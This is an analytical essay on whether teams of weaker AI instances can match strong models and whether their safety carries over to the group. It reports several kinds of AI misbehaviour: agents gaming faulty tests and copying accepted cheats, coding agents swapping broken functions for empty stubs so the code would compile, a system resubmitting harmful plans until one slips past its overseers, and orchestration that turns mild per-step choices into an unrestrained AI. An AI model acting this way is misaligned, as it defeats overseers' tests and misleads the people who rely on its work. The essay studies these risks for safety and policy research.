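Picking is easy with a checker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an instance succeeds once in a hundred attempts (*p* = 0.01), the probability that 500 attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 0.99, and the checker identifies that success.

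The same 500 attempts contain about five right answers and 495 wrong ones. Without a checker, a random pick is right 1% of the time, no better than a single attempt. If a reviewer accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty, about five right and 25 wrong answers remain, so a random pick from these has a one in six chance of being right. A second, independent reviewer of the same quality would raise that chance to about four in five. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and accepts the same 25 wrong answers, the chance stays at one in six.

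### Picking without a checker

In machine learning, *boosting* combines many predictors, each only slightly better than chance, into an accurate one. Galanti (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting*, asks whether teams of language-model instances can do something similar, and names four things they need:

- *Coverage*: at least one of the attempts is good.
- *Identifiability*: the team can tell good attempts from bad ones.
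- *Progress*: good steps lead to a finished solution.
- *Diversity*: the instances don't all fail on the same tasks.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real software, each with hidden tests that decide whether a repair works. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, repaired 67.0% of the faults in one attempt. When it made eight attempts at each fault, at least one worked for 79.0% of them.

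The team could not see the hidden tests, so further calls to nano chose among the repairs. Some calls discarded repairs that looked wrong. Others compared the remaining repairs in pairs, in both orders, and a repair won only if it was preferred both times. The repair with the most wins was correct for 76.4% of the faults. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of late 2025, scored about the same working alone.

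A team of nano instances matches Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified. This is direct evidence against limiting model strength by a programming test score, because a rule that permitted only models scoring below 70% on that test would forbid Gemini 3 Pro but allow nano.

In theory, the judges can be quite poor. Suppose a team makes *k* attempts at a step, each with a chance α of being good, and compares every pair *r* times. If each comparison favours the good attempt with a probability of 1/2 + σ, and all the calls are independent, the chance of ending up with a bad attempt is at most

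(1 − α)^k + k²e^(−2rσ²).

The first term is the chance that no attempt is good, and the second is an upper bound on the chance that the judges pick a bad attempt even though a good one exists. With eight attempts and σ = 0.4, which is close to what the researchers measured on school mathematics, 29 comparisons per pair bring the second term below 1%. With σ = 0.09, the same result takes about 540 comparisons per pair.

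In practice, extra comparisons stopped helping far sooner. Using comparisons alone, nano's team solved 76.2% of the tasks with three votes per pair and 75.9% with 15, presumably because repeated calls to one model tend to repeat the same misjudgment. Better information helped more. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6% when the judges of another model's repairs could also read the surrounding code. Ought's judges had too little information because they saw only fragments of a review.

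On other tasks, the effect of picking ranged from very helpful to harmful. In Blocksworld, where a model plans how to rearrange stacked blocks, picking raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%, but a simple program that checks plans did equally well with about a sixth of the tokens. In CommonGen, where a model must write text that includes certain concepts, picking lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%, because the judges preferred texts for reasons other than including all the concepts.

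Making more attempts can't supply the missing information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a task in which every possible action except one is good, and nothing in the attempts reveals which one is bad. No judge can learn to reject the bad action, however many attempts it sees.

### Checking the steps as well as the result

On long tasks, a team must recognise good steps as well as good final answers. A finished sudoku is easy to check, but it can be very hard to tell whether a half-filled grid still has a solution. Sunkaraneni and colleagues proved that, if a standard assumption about hard computing problems is true, a fast checker for finished answers does not in general provide a fast way to judge the steps towards them.

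Testing each step can greatly reduce the work needed to finish a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and an instance gets each one right half the time. With a checker that can test every step, the instance needs about 20 tries at single steps to finish. If the checker can test only the finished result, the instance needs more than 10,000 steps on average, because only one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds.

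Feedback at each step helps strong models too. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 20.2% of 84 logic puzzles when it had to answer directly, and 56.0% when it could make moves, check them for broken rules and correct itself. Models that did badly at direct answers tended to gain the most from this checking, so a cap on model strength is less effective on tasks that provide this kind of feedback.

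### Where more attempts stop helping

At least one of nano's eight attempts worked on 79.0% of the software faults, and doubling the attempts to 16 raised this only to 79.2%, which is one more fault. If nano had an independent 67% chance on every fault, all eight attempts would fail only about once in 7,000 times, and practically every fault would have at least one working repair. Nano instead repairs some faults almost every time and others practically never, so the *p* in the formula has to be the chance of success on the particular task, not the average over many tasks.

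Sunkaraneni and colleagues define *blind spots* as cases in which a model has no chance of a good attempt, although sixteen failures don't prove that the chance is exactly zero. Of the faults that nano's team failed to repair, 89% had no working repair among the eight attempts, so even perfect judges could have done little better.

The researchers also compared four models with a simpler way of picking, which gives slightly different figures for nano:

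| Model | Average single attempt | Team's pick from eight attempts | At least one of the eight works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% |

The models' success rates differ by almost 15 percentage points on a single attempt, but by less than five when only one of eight attempts has to work. Restricting developers to the weakest of these models would therefore do little to limit a group with its own reliable tests. The remaining fifth of the faults, which eight attempts left unfixed, gives more reason to think limits can work. If building a successor requires something that no permitted model can do, running more copies won't help.

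Changing a group's tools, its instructions or the way it splits the task may reduce its blind spots. Mixing different models also helps if one can solve problems that the others cannot. Just telling copies of one model to play different roles may help little. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) found that assigned roles changed the wording of the instances' written reasoning but barely changed its meaning, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into numbers for comparison.

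### Teams and single models at equal cost

Nano's team made eight attempts and dozens of comparisons per fault, while the stronger models worked alone, but the costs were similar. With three votes per pair, the team solved 76.2% of faults at about $1.10 per fault, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% at about $1.05. Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, since the systems ran under different settings. With that caveat, the result suggests that a team can replace a stronger model without costing much more, at least on a task where the weak model already succeeds two times in three.

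Studies that limit computation more strictly usually compare a team with a single instance of the same model, so they test whether teamwork is a good use of computation, not whether weak models can replace strong ones.

Teams of agents have often looked better than they are because researchers compared them with a single answer from one model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the lone model could also give several answers. On average, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines with several answers or a matched budget.

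One of the nine studies had five instances answer a question and then debate it. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote on the five first answers 74.7%, and the debate 71.5%. The vote used only answers written before the debate, so the discussion made the group less accurate and increased token use. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for token use, a two-round debate among five instances uses as many tokens as about 20 separate answers, if questions and answers are equally long.

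Discussion can make a group of instances less accurate. Suppose that in each round 30% of the instances with a wrong answer switch to the right one, while 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. After one round, a group that starts 60% right improves to 66%, but a group that starts 80% right falls to 78%. The break-even point is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if every instance has already read the same material, messages between them can't add information about the answer, though the messages may still prompt useful thinking. Teams have more to gain when each member holds different evidence, as in most large projects, but the members have to share it well. In an experiment with an open-weight model, debating teams with divided evidence scored worse than random guessing.

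Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, kept the total amount of thinking equal. They used questions that require several linked facts, and gave a fixed allowance of thinking tokens either to one instance or to a team that had to share it. They tested four models and five team designs. Three of the designs are shown here with their average accuracy:

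| Arrangement | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Two debaters | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Workers on separate subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% |

The teams led only with a budget of 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for any useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single instance was the best or statistically tied with the best. They argue that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from, and usually contains less. They assume that a single instance can use its whole context well. If the context is too long or cluttered for that, a team may do as well.

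These results are mildly discouraging for amplification, which has to compete with developers who don't divide their tasks. The arrangement most like factored cognition, with separate subtasks, did worst of those shown at 500 tokens. But the results are no more encouraging for limits on each instance, because dividing the thinking lowered these three teams' scores by between one and five points at 500 tokens, and a determined group could use more tokens to try to make up the loss. Tran and Kiela also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which, at equal computation, teams helped weaker models most and could hurt stronger ones. If that holds generally, the instances that a strict cap permits would gain the most from teamwork.

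### Porting Bun with 64 instances

Benchmark tasks are short, whereas building a successor is a large project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project, the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, used instances of a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, which translated the 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner thought a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

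Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide, then tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files. At the fixing stage, 64 instances worked at once in groups of four. In each group, one instance fixed the code, two looked for mistakes, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

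At each stage, a program produced the next list of jobs. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors, and the system divided them among the agents. Then Bun's test suite, which has a million checks, showed which features still failed. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By July, Willison had found that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was running on the Rust version of Bun.

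A person had to supervise the group. Early on, instances that shared a folder ran commands that disrupted each other's work. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner read the output, noticed problems like these and had the instructions changed.

The port is strong evidence that a very large engineering task can be split among separate instances. It is much weaker evidence about what limited instances can do, because all 64 ran Anthropic's newest model. The old program also determined almost everything the new one should do, so the group needed little insight into what to build. A weak instance can learn from a million checks that its repair has failed, but not how to write a better one.

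### Research tasks at OpenAI

Building a successor takes research as well as engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete researchers' tasks without help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report on the same study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

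| Kind of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These agents use OpenAI's strong models, so weaker ones would presumably do worse on a single attempt. More attempts might make up part of the difference. With a reliable checker and independent tries, three attempts at March's 23% success rate would succeed 54% of the time, compared with 46% for one attempt at October's rate. This estimate is optimistic because, as the software faults show, an agent that fails a task once is often likely to fail it again.

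Much of this work also lacks a checker. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Making 500 attempts doesn't help if a researcher has to read each one closely. OpenAI's figures are also less reliable as a measure of progress because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

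Even so, by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind the company's recent models, although some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with an agent (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training). Researchers also thought they were better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one was not at all confident that this would last.

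### Building AI and overseeing it

Many weak attempts can replace a strong one when each attempt takes few resources and a reliable test can find the good ones. Parts of AI development fit this description well, including some at which agents usually fail, such as writing code that serves models. A new version of that code should give the same answers as the old one and run faster, and a program can measure both. A group of agents could discard three bad versions for every good one and still make progress.

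Testing a new training method is more expensive. If each test needs a full $10 million training run, 500 attempts cost $5 billion. A group would have to try most of its ideas on small models first, and results from small models don't always hold for large ones. A strong researcher who needs only five attempts has an advantage that a crowd of weak ones can't easily match. Limiting each instance is therefore most useful where progress depends on choosing well among ideas that are expensive to test.

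Some oversight tasks also come with a good test. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, whatever the AI system that submitted it intended. But judging whether a plan serves people's interests is more like the task with one hidden bad action, where the action to reject can't be identified from the attempts alone, so the judges need information from elsewhere.

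Repeated tries can also help an AI system get past its overseers. Suppose they have a 95% chance of rejecting each harmful plan, independently of the others. If the system submits 50 such plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A group building a successor benefits from repeated tries in the same way, because it needs only one good design.

Building AI is therefore closer than overseeing AI to the kind of work where many weak instances add up to a strong one. The evidence for weak instances is limited to fairly short tasks, since Sunkaraneni and colleagues mostly tested choosing among finished answers. The Bun port was a far longer task, but it used strong instances and an existing design. A team of weak instances would also need research ideas good enough to justify expensive training runs, and if those ideas lie in the team's blind spot, more attempts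 will not produce them.

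## Whether the safety of the parts carries over to the group

A team of AI instances that repairs software mainly needs to be competent, but one that oversees a stronger AI must also be trustworthy. Supporters of amplification hope that the team will be trustworthy if its members are. People who limit each instance similarly assume that instances which are harmless alone will stay harmless together. Both are wrong if combining instances makes the group more competent but doesn't keep it as safe as its members.

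### Workers who understand only a fragment

Yudkowsky raised this possibility in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He started from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room gives sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the room orders a meal, the person's taste in food doesn't influence the order.

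Good intentions could get lost in the same way. If many kind people run a program by hand, each following rules to change one symbol at a time, the program does what it would do on an ordinary computer. Letting them break the rules when they see fit doesn't help, because none of them can tell which change would lead to a better outcome.

Christiano described to Yudkowsky a large group of people who each live for one day and pass questions to one another, though none of them sees the whole problem. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and tested the idea on Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training uses the rates at which the network's error changes as each of its internal numbers changes. Hessian-free optimization also uses how those rates change, without writing out the enormous table (the Hessian) that lists all of these second-order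 changes. Yudkowsky chose this method because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use it. His workers get no further than algebra before their day ends, so none of them comes to understand the method.

The only way he could see for such workers to invent the method was to carry out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. He compared a worker in that position to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The group would have the capability, but no member could judge whether its work served good or evil ends.

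On this view, a group of one-day workers either never reaches the difficult idea or reaches it through a process its members can't steer. The first would disappoint supporters of amplification and reassure people who rely on limits on each instance. The second would be bad for both, because no member could steer the group away from building a successor.

Ordinary organisations suggest some middle ground. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, yet airliners do roughly what their makers intend. The people who join the parts together, however, understand enough about them to test the result, and they have had years to learn. Workers limited to one day have neither that understanding nor the time to gain it. Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against instances that start with an engineer's knowledge and can read the whole design.

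### Adding capability without harmful optimization

Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties, but said he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, such as a search that keeps whatever scores best, regardless of how it got the score. He therefore wanted to build weak agents that do no such searching internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat the process.

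Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could manage the second step. A group might gain ability by trying vast numbers of ideas and keeping those its members approve of most. If the resulting system became much smarter than members with an IQ of 90 who live for one day, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them into approving. Christiano accepted that this would put the project "back to square one".

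The main disagreement is whether splitting and recombining thought can add enough capability without that kind of search. Christiano proposed to settle it by finding simple, concrete tasks on which the two of them would predict different results and running the experiments. He didn't plan to use the invention of Hessian-free optimization as one of the tasks, since it was far beyond 2018 machine learning, but he thought groups could do things that seemed harder to him.

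Later experiments have mostly tested whether groups get right answers, and some of the most impressive ones relied on selection. A team of GPT-5.4 nano instances matched a stronger model by writing eight repairs for each fault and keeping the one its judges preferred. This is a mild form of the optimization Christiano wanted to avoid, and it is probably harmless with eight repairs. With eight million, the risk would be greater, because the selected repair might be the one that benefits most from the judges' mistakes. Results like this support the claim that weak instances add up to a strong one, but they don't show that Christiano's safer way of combining them would work as well.

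A group can also begin a harmful search by accident. In Christiano's example, a group first asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, and a sensible worker would answer it. But together they make the group optimize hard for its description of the user, including any errors in it. Christiano thought good sense wouldn't be enough to avoid such combinations, because the people involved would need to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble. He regarded that as an open theoretical problem.

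A group of AI agents can go wrong without any agent making a mistake. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which AI agents divided the products among themselves or competed less, although nobody had told them to. Each agent pursued the goal it had been given, and auditing the agents one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

Something similar can happen when AI agents do safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that such agents share weights, training and data, so their findings can rest on the same hidden assumptions. If people misjudge how strongly the findings depend on one another, the overall assessment may be badly wrong even though no single piece of evidence is. For example, suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, all five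 will miss it only once in 100,000 times, but if they all fail whenever one shared assumption is wrong, all five will miss it one time in ten.

### How exact an imitation has to be

A group can preserve its members' alignment only if the members are aligned to begin with. Yudkowsky thought the most interesting idea in Christiano's plan was to align them by having them imitate a trustworthy person. An exact copy of that person's behaviour would be as trustworthy as the person, whereas a system trained to win the person's approval might not be.

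An inexact copy may be much worse, depending on how it differs. Yudkowsky would still mostly trust an imitation of Christiano that differed from him only in being five IQ points less clever. He would trust an imitation with nothing if all anyone knew was that people couldn't tell it from a human in conversation, because it might have any harmful property that people can't detect. He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as people need pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator even though they are far cleverer than one.

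Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He relied on a more capable overseer with some insight into how the weaker agent thinks, and on techniques for finding the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly. The overseer would be an amplified group from the previous round, so trust in each round depends on trust in the one before. For example, a group that loses its members' alignment in round five would oversee the training in round six.

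A limit on each instance shortens this chain if it stops developers from distilling stronger models, because they then have fewer new models to trust. The limit doesn't make the first model trustworthy or help its copies keep track of what they are doing together.

### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

Even well-meaning workers sometimes misbehave, and splitting a task among them makes the group less reliable, as it does with ordinary mistakes. Christiano called the problem of reversing this decline *reliability amplification*.

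In his solution, three copies discuss a decision and each propose an action. The copies then say which proposals they approve of, and the group picks at random from those with the most approvals. If the copies fail independently, each 1% of the time, two or more fail together about three times in 10,000. Exactly one fails about three times in 100, and the result then depends on whether the other two can recognise its proposal as bad.

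| What the two good copies can do | How often the group fails |
|---|---|
| Always reject the bad proposal | 0.03% |
| Let it through half as often as a random pick would | 0.5% |
| Nothing better than a random pick | 1%, the same as one copy |

Copies can vote on a move in Towers of Hanoi because the good answers all match, but combining their answers is harder when good answers differ. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. Unless the copies can recognise good answers other than their own, no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%. On a long project, if the group adopts the first step of one copy's plan, it comes to depend on that copy, because only that copy knows how the plan continues. To avoid this, the copies have to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

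The copies also need to be about equally able. Two friendly humans can't reliably outvote a malicious superintelligence, because it could make proposals whose flaws they would never see. And discussion takes time that the copies could have used to work on the problem, so each round of reliability amplification reduces capability somewhat. Christiano hoped that alternating it with ordinary amplification would raise both reliability and capability in the long run, which he thought was plausible but not certain.

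Extra copies don't help against an input that makes every copy fail. An argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade the others too. *Security amplification* is Christiano's name for building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. The group splits each input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. If the simplest argument that could corrupt a copy takes a full page, and no copy receives more than a paragraph, the group can process a whole book without any copy seeing an attack.

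Christiano measured simplicity by probability instead of length. A message counts as simple if it would soon turn up among messages generated at random in a sensible way. He guessed that a careful, well-briefed person could face 100 million random messages without meeting one that worked as an attack, but he would not have trusted the same person with 10³⁰.

The group loses some of its skills when each instance sees only a small piece of a task. A translator who never sees a whole French sentence translates it worse, and after enough rounds of splitting, the group may know no French and have to suggest a dictionary instead of translating. Christiano was willing to accept such losses if the group could still reason well and learn what it needed from outside sources.

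His remedy also makes Yudkowsky's problem worse, because a worker who sees only one paragraph is hard to corrupt but has little idea what the group is building. Small pieces also don't stop every attack. In Ought's experiments, judges who saw only a few hundred characters accepted false claims because they lacked the context that would have exposed them. A strict cap on each instance's context would therefore protect it from long manipulative arguments but make it more vulnerable to short misleading ones.

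### Picking the best of many mild proposals

Mildness is easier to analyse than alignment, because the quantilizer gives it an exact definition. By picking only from the top fraction *q* of a trusted base distribution, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Let p(a) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, and c(a) its harm, which can't be negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most

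(1/q) × the sum of p(a) c(a) over all actions.

According to MIRI, an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions does at most 10 times as much harm on average as one that picks from the base distribution, and an agent that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. This limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score, because a quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the guarantee allows.

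Taylor's bound covers one choice by one agent. Short derivations extend it to groups:

| Arrangement | Ceiling on expected harm, as a multiple of the base distribution's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One quantilizer makes one choice | 1/q | 100 for q = 0.01 |
| N quantilizers make proposals, and the group carries out the best | N/q | 100,000 for q = 0.01 and N = 1,000 |
| N quantilizers make proposals, and the group picks at random from the top fraction r of them | 1/(qr) | 1,000 for q = 0.01 and r = 0.1 |
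| Quantilizers make n separate choices, and the harms simply add up | 1/q, for the total | 10 for q = 0.1 |
| Quantilizers make n separate choices, and the harm depends on the combination | q⁻ⁿ | 1,000,000 for q = 0.1 and n = 6 |

The second row follows because the group can carry out an action only if at least one instance proposed it. Each instance proposes action *a* with probability at most p(a)/q, so the chance that at least one of N instances does is at most N × p(a)/q. This bound assumes that all instances use the same base distribution and the same *q*, and that proposals do no harm unless the group carries them out. It holds for any method of picking the winning proposal.

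The actual risk can come close to this upper bound. Suppose the base distribution would produce a harmful plan once in ten million times, and that plan scores higher than every other. One quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it once in 100,000 times. If 1,000 independent quantilizers make proposals and the group always carries out the highest-scoring one, it carries out the harmful plan about 1% of the time. The group is therefore roughly as dangerous as a single quantilizer with *q* = 0.00001, which is barely restricted.

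Picking at random from all the proposals would keep the original ceiling of 100 but lose the benefit of having many. The third row is a compromise in which the group picks at random from the best tenth of the proposals, so each proposal has at most a 1/(rN) chance of winning. Since there are N chances to propose an action, the N cancels, and the ceiling stays at 1,000 however many instances take part. Mildness can carry over to a group, but only if the orchestrator is also mild, which a limit on each instance doesn't require.

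### Many small choices

Groups that split a task make many choices instead of one. If each choice causes its own separate harm, the expected total stays within the original ceiling. For instance, if six hospital departments each waste some money and each quantilizes with *q* = 0.1, their expected total waste is at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution.

When a harm depends on a combination of choices, quantilizing each choice can raise its probability much more. Suppose six managers each pick one of 100 equally likely changes to the rota, and exactly one combination leaves the emergency ward empty at night. Under the base distribution, this happens once in 100⁶ (a trillion) times. Now suppose each manager quantilizes with *q* = 0.1, and every change in the bad combination is among its manager's ten favourites. Each manager then picks that change one time in ten, so the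 ward is left empty once in a million times. This is still rare, but it is a million times more likely than before, because the six factors of 1/*q* multiply. The calculation assumes that the managers choose independently, both under the base distribution and as quantilizers.

Taylor gave an example with far more choices. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a fair coin flip, so no single decision can become more than twice as likely as it is under that distribution. A computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. With the right sequence of trades, the system would write and start an unrestrained AI.

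Taylor noted that separate quantilizers would not produce such a sequence by themselves. But an orchestrator could make them do it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 that chooses between two equally likely options always takes the one with the higher score. Anyone who sets the score for each minute can therefore dictate every trade and write any program, while each instance makes only ordinary choices. Building a real successor could work in much the same way, since much of the work is what AI engineers do every day.

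Quantilizing the whole plan instead of each step avoids the problem. With *q* = 0.125 and two choices, the ceiling is 8 if the agent ranks pairs of actions and picks from the top eighth, but 64 if it makes the two choices separately. But ranking whole plans requires someone who can see the whole project and knows how likely each complete plan is under the base distribution. This becomes very difficult for a project with thousands of steps, and in strict factored cognition nobody sees the whole. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, so these ceilings are best read as a general warning that the combined result may not be mild even if each instance is mild and every step is ordinary.

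### Cheating that spreads between agents

There is experimental evidence that groups of AI agents can also lose their members' honesty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by having its program return the wrong answer for only that input.

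Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, the agents could read a file showing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that gap probably reflects the problems themselves, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will also tempt its teammates. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the cheats and changing only how many the agents saw:

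| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | Cheated after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The first figure for gpt-5.6-luna is so high because the agents had also read a sentence saying the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. A group's rules for accepting work can therefore lead the first agent to cheat, and the shared file then spreads the cheating to other agents.

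Many agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. When the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an accepted one may serve as permission, and because any cheat, accepted or not, shows them how to get past a test that honest code can't pass.

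Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the others who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

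Warnings worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Voting can't correct a group in this state. If five agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, at least three of them cheat about 0.3% of the time. If each cheats 94% of the time, at least three cheat 99.8% of the time. Someone who had tested each agent alone would have predicted 0.3%.

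The model makes a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that a sufficiently honest model can stay honest when other agents cheat. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cases in which bad behaviour seems to have spread between agents. It is unclear how strongly it spread, because those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

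The shared file also lets agents build on one another's work. MAKER's calls couldn't copy a cheat because they never saw each other's answers, but a group can hardly invent something new that way. Limiting each instance to one job may keep bad habits from carrying over, provided the next instance doesn't find the cheat in a shared file. When the same agents moved on to a new problem with an empty file, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

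Cheating would hinder a dangerous group too, because agents that fake their test results build a successor that only looks good. But whoever runs such a group can hide some hard problems from the agents and discard every version that fails to solve them. Overseers usually have no hidden test, so they depend much more on the honesty of the agents that help them.

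## Limits on the group instead of the instance

A group of instances can be more capable and less honest than any of its members. A regulator could limit such a group's *aggregate capability*, meaning what the group can do with all its instances, their total runtime, shared memory, tools and human helpers. Nobody can measure this directly, so a rule would have to count the things that produce it.

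### What to count

| What a rule could count | Example of a cap | How a group could gain capability under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000 instances at once on one project | Run them for longer |
| Total runtime | 10,000 instance-hours for one project | Use faster chips, so that each hour holds more work |
| Total computation | A set number of operations a month, for training and running models together | Use more efficient algorithms, or rent computers under another name |
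| Shared memory | A maximum size for the files that instances leave for each other | Keep notes on outside websites |
| Communication | A maximum number of messages between instances | Send fewer, longer messages |
| Human help | A maximum number of people working with the instances | Hire contractors who don't know what the project is |

Total computation is the most useful of these because it covers copies and runtime together. But a fixed cap gets looser as algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a given AI workload by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, the same cap would allow about 27 times as much work after three years.

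Someone also has to decide which instances belong to the group. An AI company may run a million instances for unrelated customers, while a single project may rent instances from five companies. A cap on each company would restrict the unrelated customers and might not restrict the project.

The other quantities matter less as single instances can work for longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A 500-hour project could be split into 500 one-hour pieces, but only 32 pieces of up to 16 hours. With so few handovers, a cap on messages or shared files would hardly slow the group down.

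Human help is the easiest item to forget. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason and thought the most likely cause was the use of AI in the research. Yet according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The group that sped up therefore consisted of both people and instances, and a cap that counted only the instances would leave out the members with the most important ideas.

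### A patchwork of weaker agents

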